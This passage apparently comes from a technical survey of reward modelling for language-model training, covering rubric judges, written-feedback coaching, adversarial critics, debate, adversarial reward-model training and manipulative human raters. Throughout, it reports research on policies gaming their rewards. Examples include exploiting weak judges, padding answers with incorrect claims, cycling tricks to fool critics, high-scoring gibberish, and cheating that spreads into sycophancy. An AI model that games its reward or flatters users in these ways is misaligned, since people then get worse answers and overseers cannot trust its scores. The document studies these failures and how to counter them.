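The judge first lists the main differences between the answers, then writes weighted criteria based on them. It chooses the criteria by following a fixed set of written guidelines, called a meta-rubric. For each criterion, the judge gives a score from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better). The overall result is the weighted average of these scores. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for practical help and 0.4 for warmth. If the practical answer is slightly more helpful (+1) but much colder (−2), its result is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the sympathetic answer wins.

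Jia and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks, using Qwen3-235B as the judge. The best open scalar reward model was a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best scalar model | Open Rubric System |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench v2 | Picking the better answer in chat, reasoning and safety | 84.1 | 90.7 |
| PPE Preference, Chinese part | Predicting people's preferences between models' answers | 79.6 | 82.3 |
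| RM-Bench | Noticing small differences in content despite differences in style | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| JudgeBench | Judging complex reasoning without being swayed by length or position | 80.0 | 91.6 |

The Open Rubric System averaged 89.4, 5.1 points above the 84.3 reported for the scalar model. All four benchmarks measure whether a judge picks the answer already labelled as better. The largest gain was on JudgeBench, which tests reasoning, while the gain on people's preferences was 2.7 points. Jia and colleagues also used strong language models to help flag obvious labelling errors in the preference data. If they left those pairs out of the results, this may have favoured a judge that is itself a language model.

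The rubric system's much larger judge explains only part of its lead. When both methods used Qwen3-8B, the rubric system still averaged 82.6 and the scalar model 77.6. But the best scalar model, which was about the same size, scored higher than this smaller version of the rubric system.

During training, the system compares each answer with one randomly chosen answer from the same group. It then adds points for passing checks that a program can make, such as a word limit, and subtracts points for failing them. Jia and colleagues trained the same 235-billion-parameter policy on the same data with this reward and with a scalar reward model. The policy averaged 71.3 over five benchmarks with this reward and 68.4 with the scalar reward model.

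| Benchmark | Scalar reward model | Open Rubric System |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 82.3 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (many instructions at once) | 54.8 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging written work) | 43.8 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 78.9 | 79.1 |

JudgeMark-v2 and IFScale account for almost all of the difference. The score on EQ-Bench, the benchmark closest to the conversation about the sister, fell by a point. The experiment is evidence that rubric rewards help with following instructions and judging text, but not that they improve replies to people in distress.

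The comparison also held the policy and data fixed, but not the compute used for the reward. The judge ran on 128 processors, and scoring took 45% of the time in each training step. Jia and colleagues say the slowdown compared with a scalar model was small, because the system could judge some answers while the policy was writing others.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

Like any learned score, a rubric reward can rise while answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI distinguished two causes. The judge may accept an answer that doesn't meet a criterion, or the rubric may omit something important even though the judge applies every criterion correctly.

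They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in the others. Three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the judges' verdicts. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of these three on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

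Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly accepted criteria that all three checking models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

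The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming two symptoms when three were required, and the judge marked the whole criterion as met. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation. In 29%, the answer covered the right topic but didn't make the required point. The strong judge made far fewer of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

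To look for gaps in the rubric, the researchers compared the original model's answers to those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The same three checking models rated both answers from 1 to 7, this time without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
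| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Using the rubric nearly reversed the models' verdict. On 432 of 500 prompts, there was a clear majority both with and without the rubric. On 304 of those, the majority favoured the trained policy's answer when the rubric was used and the original model's answer when it was not.

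The contents of the rubrics probably explain this. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of layout, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those for avoiding errors and other faults carried only 8.6%. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine of which ask for particular facts while the tenth forbids false statements. A short answer with three of the facts and no mistakes scores 0.4. A long answer with seven of the facts and two false statements scores 0.7, and a third false statement would not lower its score. In the experiment, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims also rose.

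The size of the drop in overall quality is less certain. The instructions for judging without a rubric told the models to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Ordinary readers might mind the length less. No humans rated these pairs, and the researchers ran each setting only once.

A second test, on HealthBench conversations, showed a milder form of the same pattern. Completeness rose by 0.84 and overall quality fell by 0.24. The drop in quality may have been smaller because 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's own rubrics is for avoiding faults. Over the same training run, the HealthBench score rose from 0.212 to 0.308. The HealthBench improvement described earlier is therefore good evidence that the policy learned to satisfy rubrics, but weaker evidence that its answers got better.

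Adding more criteria about what to avoid is the obvious remedy, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it. It's easy to list the facts an answer about pregnancy should contain and much harder to list every way it could mislead.

### Requests that are too open to grade

A rubric also needs a request specific enough to determine what a good answer contains. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *QUBRIC* that broad requests such as "explain machine learning" lead to vague criteria, which judges can't apply consistently. They prefer criteria that contain the knowledge needed for grading. For example, a judge can easily check whether an answer says that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, but must supply that knowledge itself to check whether an explanation is "scientifically accurate".

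QUBRIC therefore rewrites the requests. It collects answers from several strong models, extracts the main points and builds a specific scenario in which those points are the right answer. It writes the rubric by contrasting a strong model's answer with the policy's. Simply telling a model to make a request more specific worked badly because the rewritten request often cited a document that did not exist. Every answer then failed the rubric, so GRPO had no training signal.

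The researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-32B on 8,000 rewritten requests and compared it with other methods.

| Training | Arena-Hard, difficult requests | Arena-Hard, creative writing | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.0 | 51.6 | 84.0 |
| Scalar reward model with length penalty | 71.4 | 42.3 | 79.6 |
| Rubrics for the original requests | 68.6 | 51.2 | 80.4 |
| QUBRIC | 76.5 | 58.9 | 82.3 |

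Rubrics for the original requests left the model slightly worse than SFT alone on all three measures. QUBRIC did much better, and its gain in creative writing suggests that training on narrow scenarios can also help with open requests. The comparison with the scalar reward model is less informative, because training with that reward model made answers so long that they exceeded the benchmarks' limits, even with the penalty.

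QUBRIC makes feedback less subjective by changing the question. For example, the message about the sister might become a scenario in which she wrote "I need some space" two weeks ago, and the answer must say what to do next in two or three sentences. A rubric could then require the answer to respect her wish. The original message lacks this detail, and two careful readers could still disagree about the best reply to it.

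### Judges that write out their reasons

Like the reasoning judges described earlier, a generative reward model writes an analysis of the answers before it gives a verdict. The analysis can help the model notice details it would otherwise miss, and people can read it. But training usually rewards only the verdict and its format, so the model can receive full reward for a correct choice even when its reasons are bad.

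Written reasons also don't guarantee better verdicts. In the results that Jia and colleagues collected, two generative judges with 70 billion parameters scored 56.6 and 60.0 on JudgeBench, while the best scalar model, with 8 billion, scored 80.0. A newer generative judge scored 82.0. These models were trained on different data, so the figures don't isolate the effect of writing reasons.

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested in *C2* whether a rubric helps such a judge, using RM-Bench pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. They trained judges on 5,000 preference labels, then gave them rubrics written by the untrained versions of the same models. GPT-5 sorted the rubrics into good and poor ones.

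| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Poor rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

A poor rubric made the judges less accurate than no rubric. The difference between good and poor rubrics is probably somewhat inflated, because GPT-5 rated them partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the other. A developer who doesn't yet know which answer is better can't select rubrics this way.

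C2 trains a judge to reject misleading rubrics. For each labelled pair, a model writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers measure how each one changes a judge's confidence in the correct answer. They then train one model to write rubrics like the most helpful ones, and train a judge to assess whether a rubric is helpful before using it. If the judge calls a rubric misleading, it decides again without one. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 78.5%, compared with 74.7% for an ordinary generative judge trained on the same labels. The untrained model scored 75.0%, so training the ordinary judge on preferences brought no gain for this model.

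C2 also improved the models trained on its verdicts. When it chose the preference pairs for training Tulu3-8B, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 25.0%, compared with 19.0% when the ordinary generative judge chose them. Both judges used the same preference labels, but C2 needed more computation to write and test the rubrics. Its "helpful" and "misleading" labels also depend on the original preference labels, so if the original labels favour one taste, C2 will learn to reject rubrics that express another.

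### Training on advice instead of a score

Mahmoud and colleagues also found that showing a model the rubric can raise its scores far more than training it with a reward. With the rubric in its instructions, the original model's answers to medical prompts scored 0.75 according to the three checking models. After training with the weak judge, the policy never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. The model could already meet most of the criteria, but GRPO taught it only slowly to do so without seeing them.

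A real user doesn't supply a rubric, so the policy has to learn to do without one. Ye and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, proposed a method for this in July 2026. It turns the judge into a coach and works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a request.
2. The coach, which is also a language model, reads each answer and the rubric, then writes general advice such as "Acknowledge how the person feels before suggesting anything."
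3. A teacher, usually a frozen copy of the original policy, receives the request together with the advice.
4. At each token of the policy's answer, the optimiser compares the policy's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's, and moves the policy towards the teacher.

If $x$ is the request, $e$ the advice and $y_{<t}$ the answer up to token $t$, training minimises the average over all tokens of

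$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

For example, the policy might open its reply to the message about the sister with a sympathetic word 10% of the time, while the teacher does so 60% of the time after reading the advice. The divergence at that token is 0.55, and training reduces it by making a sympathetic opening more likely. GRPO would instead give the opening the same advantage as every other token in the answer. After training, the policy no longer needs the coach or the advice.

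Ye and colleagues compared this method with GRPO on the 1-to-10 rating. Both methods used the same prompts, rubrics and feedback model, and about 180,000 answers. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B when its starting version also supplied the feedback.

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO on ratings | Coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, new requests | 78.1 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 34.5 | 37.3 | 40.0 |
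| WildBench | 17.6 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 29.1 | 30.5 | 31.0 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 73.8 | 74.3 | 76.0 |

The researchers repeated the test with a second policy, OLMo-3-7B, and with GPT-4o as the feedback model. Across all 20 comparisons, the coach method won 18, tied one and lost one. GRPO gained more on the training requests but less on new ones, which suggests that it had learned more about getting high scores from its judge.

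The two methods used similar amounts of compute, though the coach method adds a pass through the teacher for every answer. Ye and colleagues describe this addition as small next to the compute needed to write answers and feedback, but give no measurements. GPT-4o graded all the answers, and each result is an average over a run's three best checkpoints, so the absolute scores are probably a little high for both methods.

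### How much the words contribute

Ye and colleagues attribute the advantage to how much information the feedback can carry. A rating from 1 to 10 contains at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of advice from a vocabulary of 150,000 could in theory contain about 17,600. They acknowledge that this is the capacity of the text, not the amount of useful guidance in it. Most strings of 1,024 tokens are gibberish, and a page of comments might contain no more useful guidance than "be warmer".

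Their own tests with a smaller policy, Qwen3-1.7B, give a better idea of what the words contribute. The score measures performance on new WildChat requests, and IFEval checks for side effects.

| What the policy learned from | Score | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with GRPO | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| One of ten fixed suggestions | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| The judge's full critique | 67.9 | 64.6 |
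| The rubric alone | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| The coach's general advice | 68.6 | 68.8 |

The rubric alone gave 3.3 of the 3.8 points gained with the coach, although it contained no comments on the policy's answers. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the teacher the criteria, and less from the evaluator's comments on each answer. The full critique was the longest of these texts, but it led to a lower score than the rubric alone and reduced the IFEval score the most. Ye and colleagues suggest that a teacher given a critique starts to write like a critic, and that the policy copies that style.

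A suggestion chosen from a fixed list of ten contains 3.3 bits, as much as a rating, but the policy learned less from it. The usefulness of feedback evidently depends on more than the amount of information it contains.

The researchers also ran a simulation with 200 possible tokens. A policy trained on a reward with five levels could not learn which of the top-scoring tokens were better, while training directly on the target probabilities recovered these differences. This shows that coarse ratings lose information, but a finer score would also reduce the loss. The simulation also assumes that the advice describes the target perfectly.

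### Rewriting the prompt

*GEPA* (2025), by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, uses written feedback to improve a model's prompt, the instructions it receives with every request, without changing the model's parameters. The system attempts some tasks, and a language model reads the records of those attempts, including any reasoning and tool output. It then describes what went wrong, proposes a new prompt and tests it. For instance, if a record showed that a holiday-planning assistant gave ferry times without checking the season, the new prompt could tell it to check.

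Like ESSA, this is a form of evolutionary search, but the changes aren't random. The language model can propose a relevant change after reading a few failures, so a few attempts can bring a large improvement. *GEPA* learned faster than GRPO, which used 24,000 attempts, and finished with a higher score. It also beat MIPROv2, another prompt optimiser, by 12% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. The comparison with GRPO counts attempts but not the computation used to read and reflect on them, so the two methods weren't matched on total computation.

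*GEPA* also keeps the attempts on the Pareto front and combines the lessons from them. It could therefore keep one prompt that works well for bereaved users and another for people planning holidays.

This method suits mathematics because a program can check whether a new prompt gives more correct answers. In open conversation, the reflection might be that the assistant should be more sympathetic, and testing this would again require somebody's judgement.

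### Errors and choices that remain

Written feedback can specify what to change, which a score can't. This speeds up learning whether the feedback is right or wrong. Suppose an evaluator wrongly believes that longer replies are always kinder. With GRPO, the policy has to write some longer replies by chance before the evaluator can reward them. A coach with the same belief can advise adding detail, and the teacher will do so straight away. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a biased feedback model is a separate source of reward hacking, which their method doesn't address.

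Methods that use rubrics or written feedback also tend to return to a score when choosing between candidates. *GEPA* tests new prompts by their results. Ye and colleagues selected checkpoints by their scores. Jia and colleagues criticise scalar rewards for compressing preferences, but their system averages its verdicts into one number for each answer before GRPO-style training. They also chose their general guidelines by how often the resulting verdicts matched about 2,000 human preference labels. If 60% of raters prefer blunt comments on a short story, guidelines that favour bluntness will match more labels than those that favour gentleness.

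Training on advice could handle such disagreements better than maximising a score does. Suppose two thirds of the advice recommends bluntness and one third recommends gentleness, and the teacher follows whichever advice it receives 90% of the time. If the rewards were split the same way, GRPO without a KL penalty would push the policy towards always being blunt. The policy with the lowest average divergence from the teacher is blunt only about 68% of the time. However, this requires a coach that gives both kinds of advice, and a coach with one rubric and one set of habits may recommend only bluntness. Even with both kinds, someone who wants gentle comments would still get blunt ones about two thirds of the time.

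## Critics, discriminators and hostile raters

Korotyshova and colleagues proposed extending ESSA to noisy and adversarial feedback. Adversarial feedback can come from an opponent that a developer builds into training to improve the training signal by exposing weak answers or faulty scores. It can also come from hostile raters, who corrupt the signal by giving misleading labels to influence the model.

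### Telling the model's answers from human ones

Adversarial imitation trains a policy using only a collection of good example answers, so nobody has to compare answers or write a rubric. A second model, called a discriminator or critic, learns to distinguish these examples from the policy's answers. The policy receives a reward when the critic classifies its answer as an example.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses this approach to train models that reason before they answer. The example answers contain no reasoning, so calculating how probable the policy makes an expert's answer would mean summing over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. The paper's method, RARO, avoids this calculation by showing the critic an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question. It asks the critic to pick out the expert's answer or call a tie. The tie rewards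 below worked best on mathematics.

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Calls a tie | 0.55 | 0.60 |

If the critic can't tell the answers apart, guessing gives it an average reward of 0.5, so it scores higher by calling a tie. The policy then gets a steady 0.6. Without the tie option, the policy would get 0 or 1 at random, and training would reinforce whichever answers happened to get 1.

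Cai and colleagues compared RARO with several other ways of learning from the same examples. One of these, iterative DPO, repeatedly trains the policy to prefer the expert's answer to its own. Another rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable. For the two mathematical tasks, they also included reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers. For the poetry task, GPT-5 scored the poems and compared them with poems by human experts.

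| Method | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry score, 7B model | Wins against human poems, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 54.0 | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 65.4 | 5.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 66.5 | 5.1% |
| Probability of expert's answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 55.4 | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 77.3 | 25.0% |
| Checking program | 57.7% | 66.2% | – | – |

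RARO came close to the checking program on Countdown but was well behind it on DeepMath. Poetry is the most relevant test because no program can check a poem. RARO had a large lead there with the 7-billion-parameter model, but with the 3-billion-parameter model it scored only 2.1 points more than iterative DPO. No humans judged the poems, and the experiment didn't include conversation.

A critic can also learn to recognise style instead of quality. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that labelling all expert text as good and all policy text as bad encourages this. It instead counts the policy's reasoning as good if that reasoning reaches the expert's answer, and adds expert reasoning with deliberate errors as bad examples. This works when a question has a definite answer to match, but a request for comments on a short story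 has no such answer.

### Why the policy can go in circles

Suppose experts comment on short stories bluntly 60% of the time and gently 40% of the time, and the critic has to tell an expert's comment from the policy's. If the policy is always blunt, then whenever one comment is blunt and the other gentle, the gentle one must be the expert's. Once the critic learns this, the policy gets more reward for writing gentle comments. But if it writes them more than 40% of the time, the gentle comment in a mixed pair is more likely to be the policy's, and the critic learns to reward blunt comments instead. The two styles are equally rewarded only when the policy matches the experts' 60–40 split.

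This is an advantage over a fixed reward, which without a KL penalty would push the policy towards whichever style scored higher. But if the critic adjusts slowly, the policy may overshoot. It can become almost entirely gentle before gentleness stops scoring higher, and then swing back to bluntness.

Cai and colleagues found that their policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks to fool the critic, which had forgotten the earlier tricks by the time they returned. To counter this, they drew half of the critic's training pairs from a store of all the policy's past answers. Without this store, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as SFT.

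The store didn't solve the problem for poetry. The policy's reward, the critic's reward and the validation score all oscillated during training, although the validation score rose overall. Cai and colleagues don't know whether the oscillation reflects several equally good styles of poetry or harmful instability. A developer can keep the best checkpoint, as they did, but needs a separate way to judge the poems.

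*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes a model that plays chords alongside a musician. Its training includes a discriminator's reward to discourage the model from exploiting its other rewards. The paper reports that updating the discriminator during training keeps changing the reward, which destabilises the optimisation.

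### A critic that looks for one flaw

A critic can also search a single answer for its most likely flaw. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RLAC*, start from the idea that an answer is correct only if it meets every relevant criterion. Let $R(a,c)$ be 1 if answer $a$ meets criterion $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. The answer is then as good as its lowest result, and training aims for

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi_c}\,\mathbb{E}\,[R(a,c)]$$

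where the policy $\pi$ writes the answer and the critic $\pi_c$ chooses the criterion. An outside validator then checks whether the answer meets it. If the critic has found a real flaw, the critic gets 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

The critic is meant to reduce the number of checks needed. If 3 of the 30 facts in a biography are wrong, checking one fact at random finds an error only 10% of the time. A critic that has learned which facts the policy tends to invent can pick a wrong one much more often.

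Wu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies. The biographies covered 120 people in training and 50 in testing, and the validator checked facts against Wikipedia. The baselines included FactTune-FS, which checks every fact, and a method that uses the reward model ArmoRM without checking any facts.

| Method | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
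|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC's accuracy lead over FactTune-FS is small for a test on 50 people, but RLAC needed 83% fewer checks. On programming tasks, RLAC ran 192,000 tests during training, compared with 7.86 million for a method that runs all the available tests, and RLAC's average score was slightly higher. Part of that reduction came from training on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, but RLAC also ran about 73% fewer tests per problem.

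Training a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, against a fixed critic gave a slightly higher share of correct facts than training it against a critic that kept learning (82.5% against 81.7%), but only because the policy wrote less. Its biographies had 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6 when the critic kept learning. The policy soon learned to avoid the errors that the fixed critic looked for, and about 81% of the facts this critic challenged were correct, compared with about 60% for the trained critic after 16 rounds. Continuing to train the critic helps here because a trick that gets past it may not work after its next update.

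The method depends on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell slightly below its starting value. Both of their tasks had outputs that could be checked, though they expect the method to extend to writing stories. In open conversation, a critic might object that a reply to the man whose father died is presumptuous, and a validator couldn't check that objection against an encyclopedia.

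The minimum in the objective would also be a problem when people want different things. One criterion might require practical advice and another might forbid advice that the man did not request, and no reply can meet both. A good enough critic would find a failure in every reply, so all of them would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from GRPO.

### Persuasive objections that are false

If there is no validator, a judge model can decide whether an objection is sound. This is close to debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a judge picks a winner. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find an error alone can recognise it once an opponent points it out.

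A debater is rewarded for persuading the judge, which doesn't always require being right. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) therefore measures persuasiveness and accuracy separately. Two debaters read a passage and defend opposite answers to a question about it, while the judge sees only their arguments. A debater's win rate measures its persuasiveness. The judge's accuracy in debates between two copies of the same debater measures how often the arguments lead the judge to the right answer.

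*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that a critic mainly helps a judge avoid rewarding bad answers that the judge would have accepted after hearing only one side. But a critic can misdescribe a program's behaviour or invent a counterexample, which can persuade a judge that doesn't run the program.

Under the earlier formula for imperfect checkers, GRPO's training signal depends on $a-b$, the judge's acceptance rate for good answers minus its rate for bad ones. Suppose a judge alone accepts 90% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, so $a-b$ is 0.4. If a critic's sound objections lower these rates to 85% and 20%, $a-b$ rises to 0.65. If the critic also makes persuasive false objections that lower the acceptance rate for good answers to 50%, $a-b$ falls to 0.3, and the signal is worse than with the judge alone. The policy may also learn to write vague answers, because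 they contain less for the critic to object to.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests rewarding critics for testable objections, such as a specific input that breaks a program. It also recommends measuring the critic's effect on a small labelled sample and using debate only where it helps. The sample needs labels that the developer trusts, which are easier to get for programs than for advice.

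The judge's ability matters as well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructs its debaters to treat winning as their primary objective and never to concede. If the main finding, given in the title, holds more widely, results with human judges may be a poor guide to training, where the judge is usually a model.

### Retraining a reward model on its mistakes

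Another kind of opponent attacks the reward model directly. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a separate policy to write bad answers that earn high scores, then use these answers to correct the reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, needs no new human labels because a second reward model decides which answers are probably bad.

If $R_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack and $R_2$ the score from the second one, the attacking policy maximises

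$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

as long as $R_1$ is higher than the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12. With $\lambda = 10$, an answer full of gibberish that scores 1.5 on the first model and −1 on the second earns 11.5. An answer that scores 2 on both earns −18. The attacker therefore looks for answers that only the first model likes.

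The researchers kept the answers on which the models disagreed unusually strongly, paired each with an ordinary answer, and labelled the ordinary answer as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Three leading reward models were easy to attack. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method and confirmed that the attack succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases, compared with at most 24% for older methods. One reward model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to nonsense in the middle of a long text, and a third to text without punctuation. Language models were less reliable judges. For one of the reward models, people confirmed 83% of the attacks but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%, perhaps because the same answers fooled it too.

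The main training experiment used HelpSteer2-Preference, which covers general requests rather than checkable tasks. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B policies with Adv-RM and four alternatives: an ordinary reward model, two ways of combining several reward models, and RRM, which adds answers written for other prompts to its training data. Three judge models evaluated the policies' responses to 128 new prompts. The policy trained with Adv-RM kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as the one trained with the ordinary reward model. RRM was the strongest of the alternatives.

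A second experiment used a gold reward model in place of human preferences. Adv-RM only slightly raised the best score reached during training, and mainly delayed or prevented the later decline. A developer who could reliably stop at the peak would therefore gain little from Adv-RM, though the peak is usually hard to detect. Adv-RM took 672 processor-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

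*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit. A judge model preferred policies trained with its more robust reward models, and these policies had a lower KL divergence. The most heavily trained reward model did worse than the original on ordinary validation data but produced better policies. This is further evidence that accuracy on existing answers poorly predicts how a reward model will perform in training.

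As Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, Adv-RM can't find mistakes that both reward models make. If both overrate flattery, the attacking policy isn't rewarded for flattering. The method also labels unusual answers as worse without any human judgment. These labels were usually right in the gold-model experiment, but some people might like a strange answer that the second reward model scores low. Adding more of these labelled pairs didn't help, and going well beyond 1,000 made the policies worse.

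*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged. One policy learns to exploit it, while an auditor learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. When the developer then trains the real policy, the auditor reduces the reward for suspicious answers. Beigi and colleagues found that a policy trained to cheat on programming tasks also became more sycophantic, although the training did not reward sycophancy. An auditor trained on one kind of task also helped suppress exploits on others, so the method could be useful in conversation, where exploits are harder to label.

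### Training the policy and evaluator together

Several methods from 2026 update the policy's evaluator throughout training, usually by rewriting its rubrics. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, first examined an existing scheme in which a single Qwen3-8B model alternated, for fixed periods, between learning to answer requests and learning to write rubrics for them. GRPO can learn nothing from a prompt when all its answers receive the same reward, and the share of test prompts where this happened rose from 32% after 200 steps to 44% after 1,000.

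When a rubric gives every answer in a group the same reward, the answers may be nearly identical, in which case a better rubric won't help, or they may differ in ways the rubric misses. RACE, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, tells these cases apart by measuring how varied the answers are. It skips groups of near-identical answers and trains the rubric writer on varied groups with equal rewards. It also switches between training the rubric writer and training the model that answers when progress stalls, instead of on a fixed schedule. Chen and colleagues report that RACE beat the strongest fixed schedule on all eight of their tasks, which covered mathematics, programming, reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, but not open conversation.

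RACE could be riskier for subjective requests because it takes two answers that the old rubric barely separated and rewards the rubric writer for writing a new one that separates them further in the same direction. If the old gap was 0.02, a new gap of 0.05 earns the full reward. If the old scores were equal, a fixed rule decides which answer counts as better, so the rubric writer can earn full reward for an arbitrary preference between two equally good replies. Kawabata and Sugawara instead judge a rubric by whether it leads to the answer marked as better in an existing set of preference labels. A language model, not people, produced those labels, but they don't depend on an earlier rubric's scores.

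Some methods keep part of the evaluator fixed to prevent this kind of drift. In *EvoRubric* (2026), one model writes both answers and criteria, but a frozen copy of the original model screens the criteria and a frozen grader applies them. The reward also includes scores from a fixed rubric. *EvoRS* (2026) tested a reward system that changes with the policy on creative writing and role-play, which are closer to open dialogue. It reports better policies and more reliable rewards, which it attributes to updating the reward system throughout training.

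Joint training can also fail in ways that are hard to notice, with the policy and evaluator converging on answers that score well but help no one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (April 2026) warns that co-evolution is not enough if both models converge on a new, better-hidden form of reward hacking. It also cites evidence that models that generate all their own rewards often fail to become reliable evaluators without human preference data.

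### Raters who mislead

Methods that rely on human labels assume that raters report what they think. Suppose ten people rate two replies from 0 to 10. Eight of them give A an 8 and B a 6. The other two prefer B, and would honestly give A a 5 and B a 7. To help B win, they can instead give A a 0 and B a 10.

| | Average for A | Average for B | Median for A | Median for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 7.4 | 6.2 | 8 | 6 |
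| One rater exaggerates | 6.9 | 6.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Two raters exaggerate | 6.4 | 6.8 | 8 | 6 |

One rater can't reverse the averages, but two can if they coordinate. The medians don't change, because they depend only on the middle ratings.

Simple preference labels prevent this kind of exaggeration because each vote counts equally. But a small group can still decide a close comparison. If 52% of honest raters prefer A, and 5% of all raters always vote for B, A's share falls to 0.95 × 0.52 = 49.4%. Raters can also misreport their views of a third answer to help their favourite, as in the earlier Borda example.

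A developer who can limit the share of hostile votes can calculate how much they could distort the result. If response A wins 60% of the votes and at most 5% of voters are hostile, A's support among honest raters must be between 57.9% and 63.2%, so most honest raters prefer A. If A wins 52%, the range is 49.5% to 54.7%, so it is uncertain whether most of them do. The guarantee depends on the 5% limit, which the developer can't confirm from the votes alone.

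### What a guarantee against manipulation costs

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* whether training can remove raters' incentive to lie. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can get a policy they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. They assume that each rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that vary by rater, and that the goal is to maximise average value.

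Two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are provably not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, reduce the average value almost to zero by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. This works if the answers with that feature are also the ones the rater likes.

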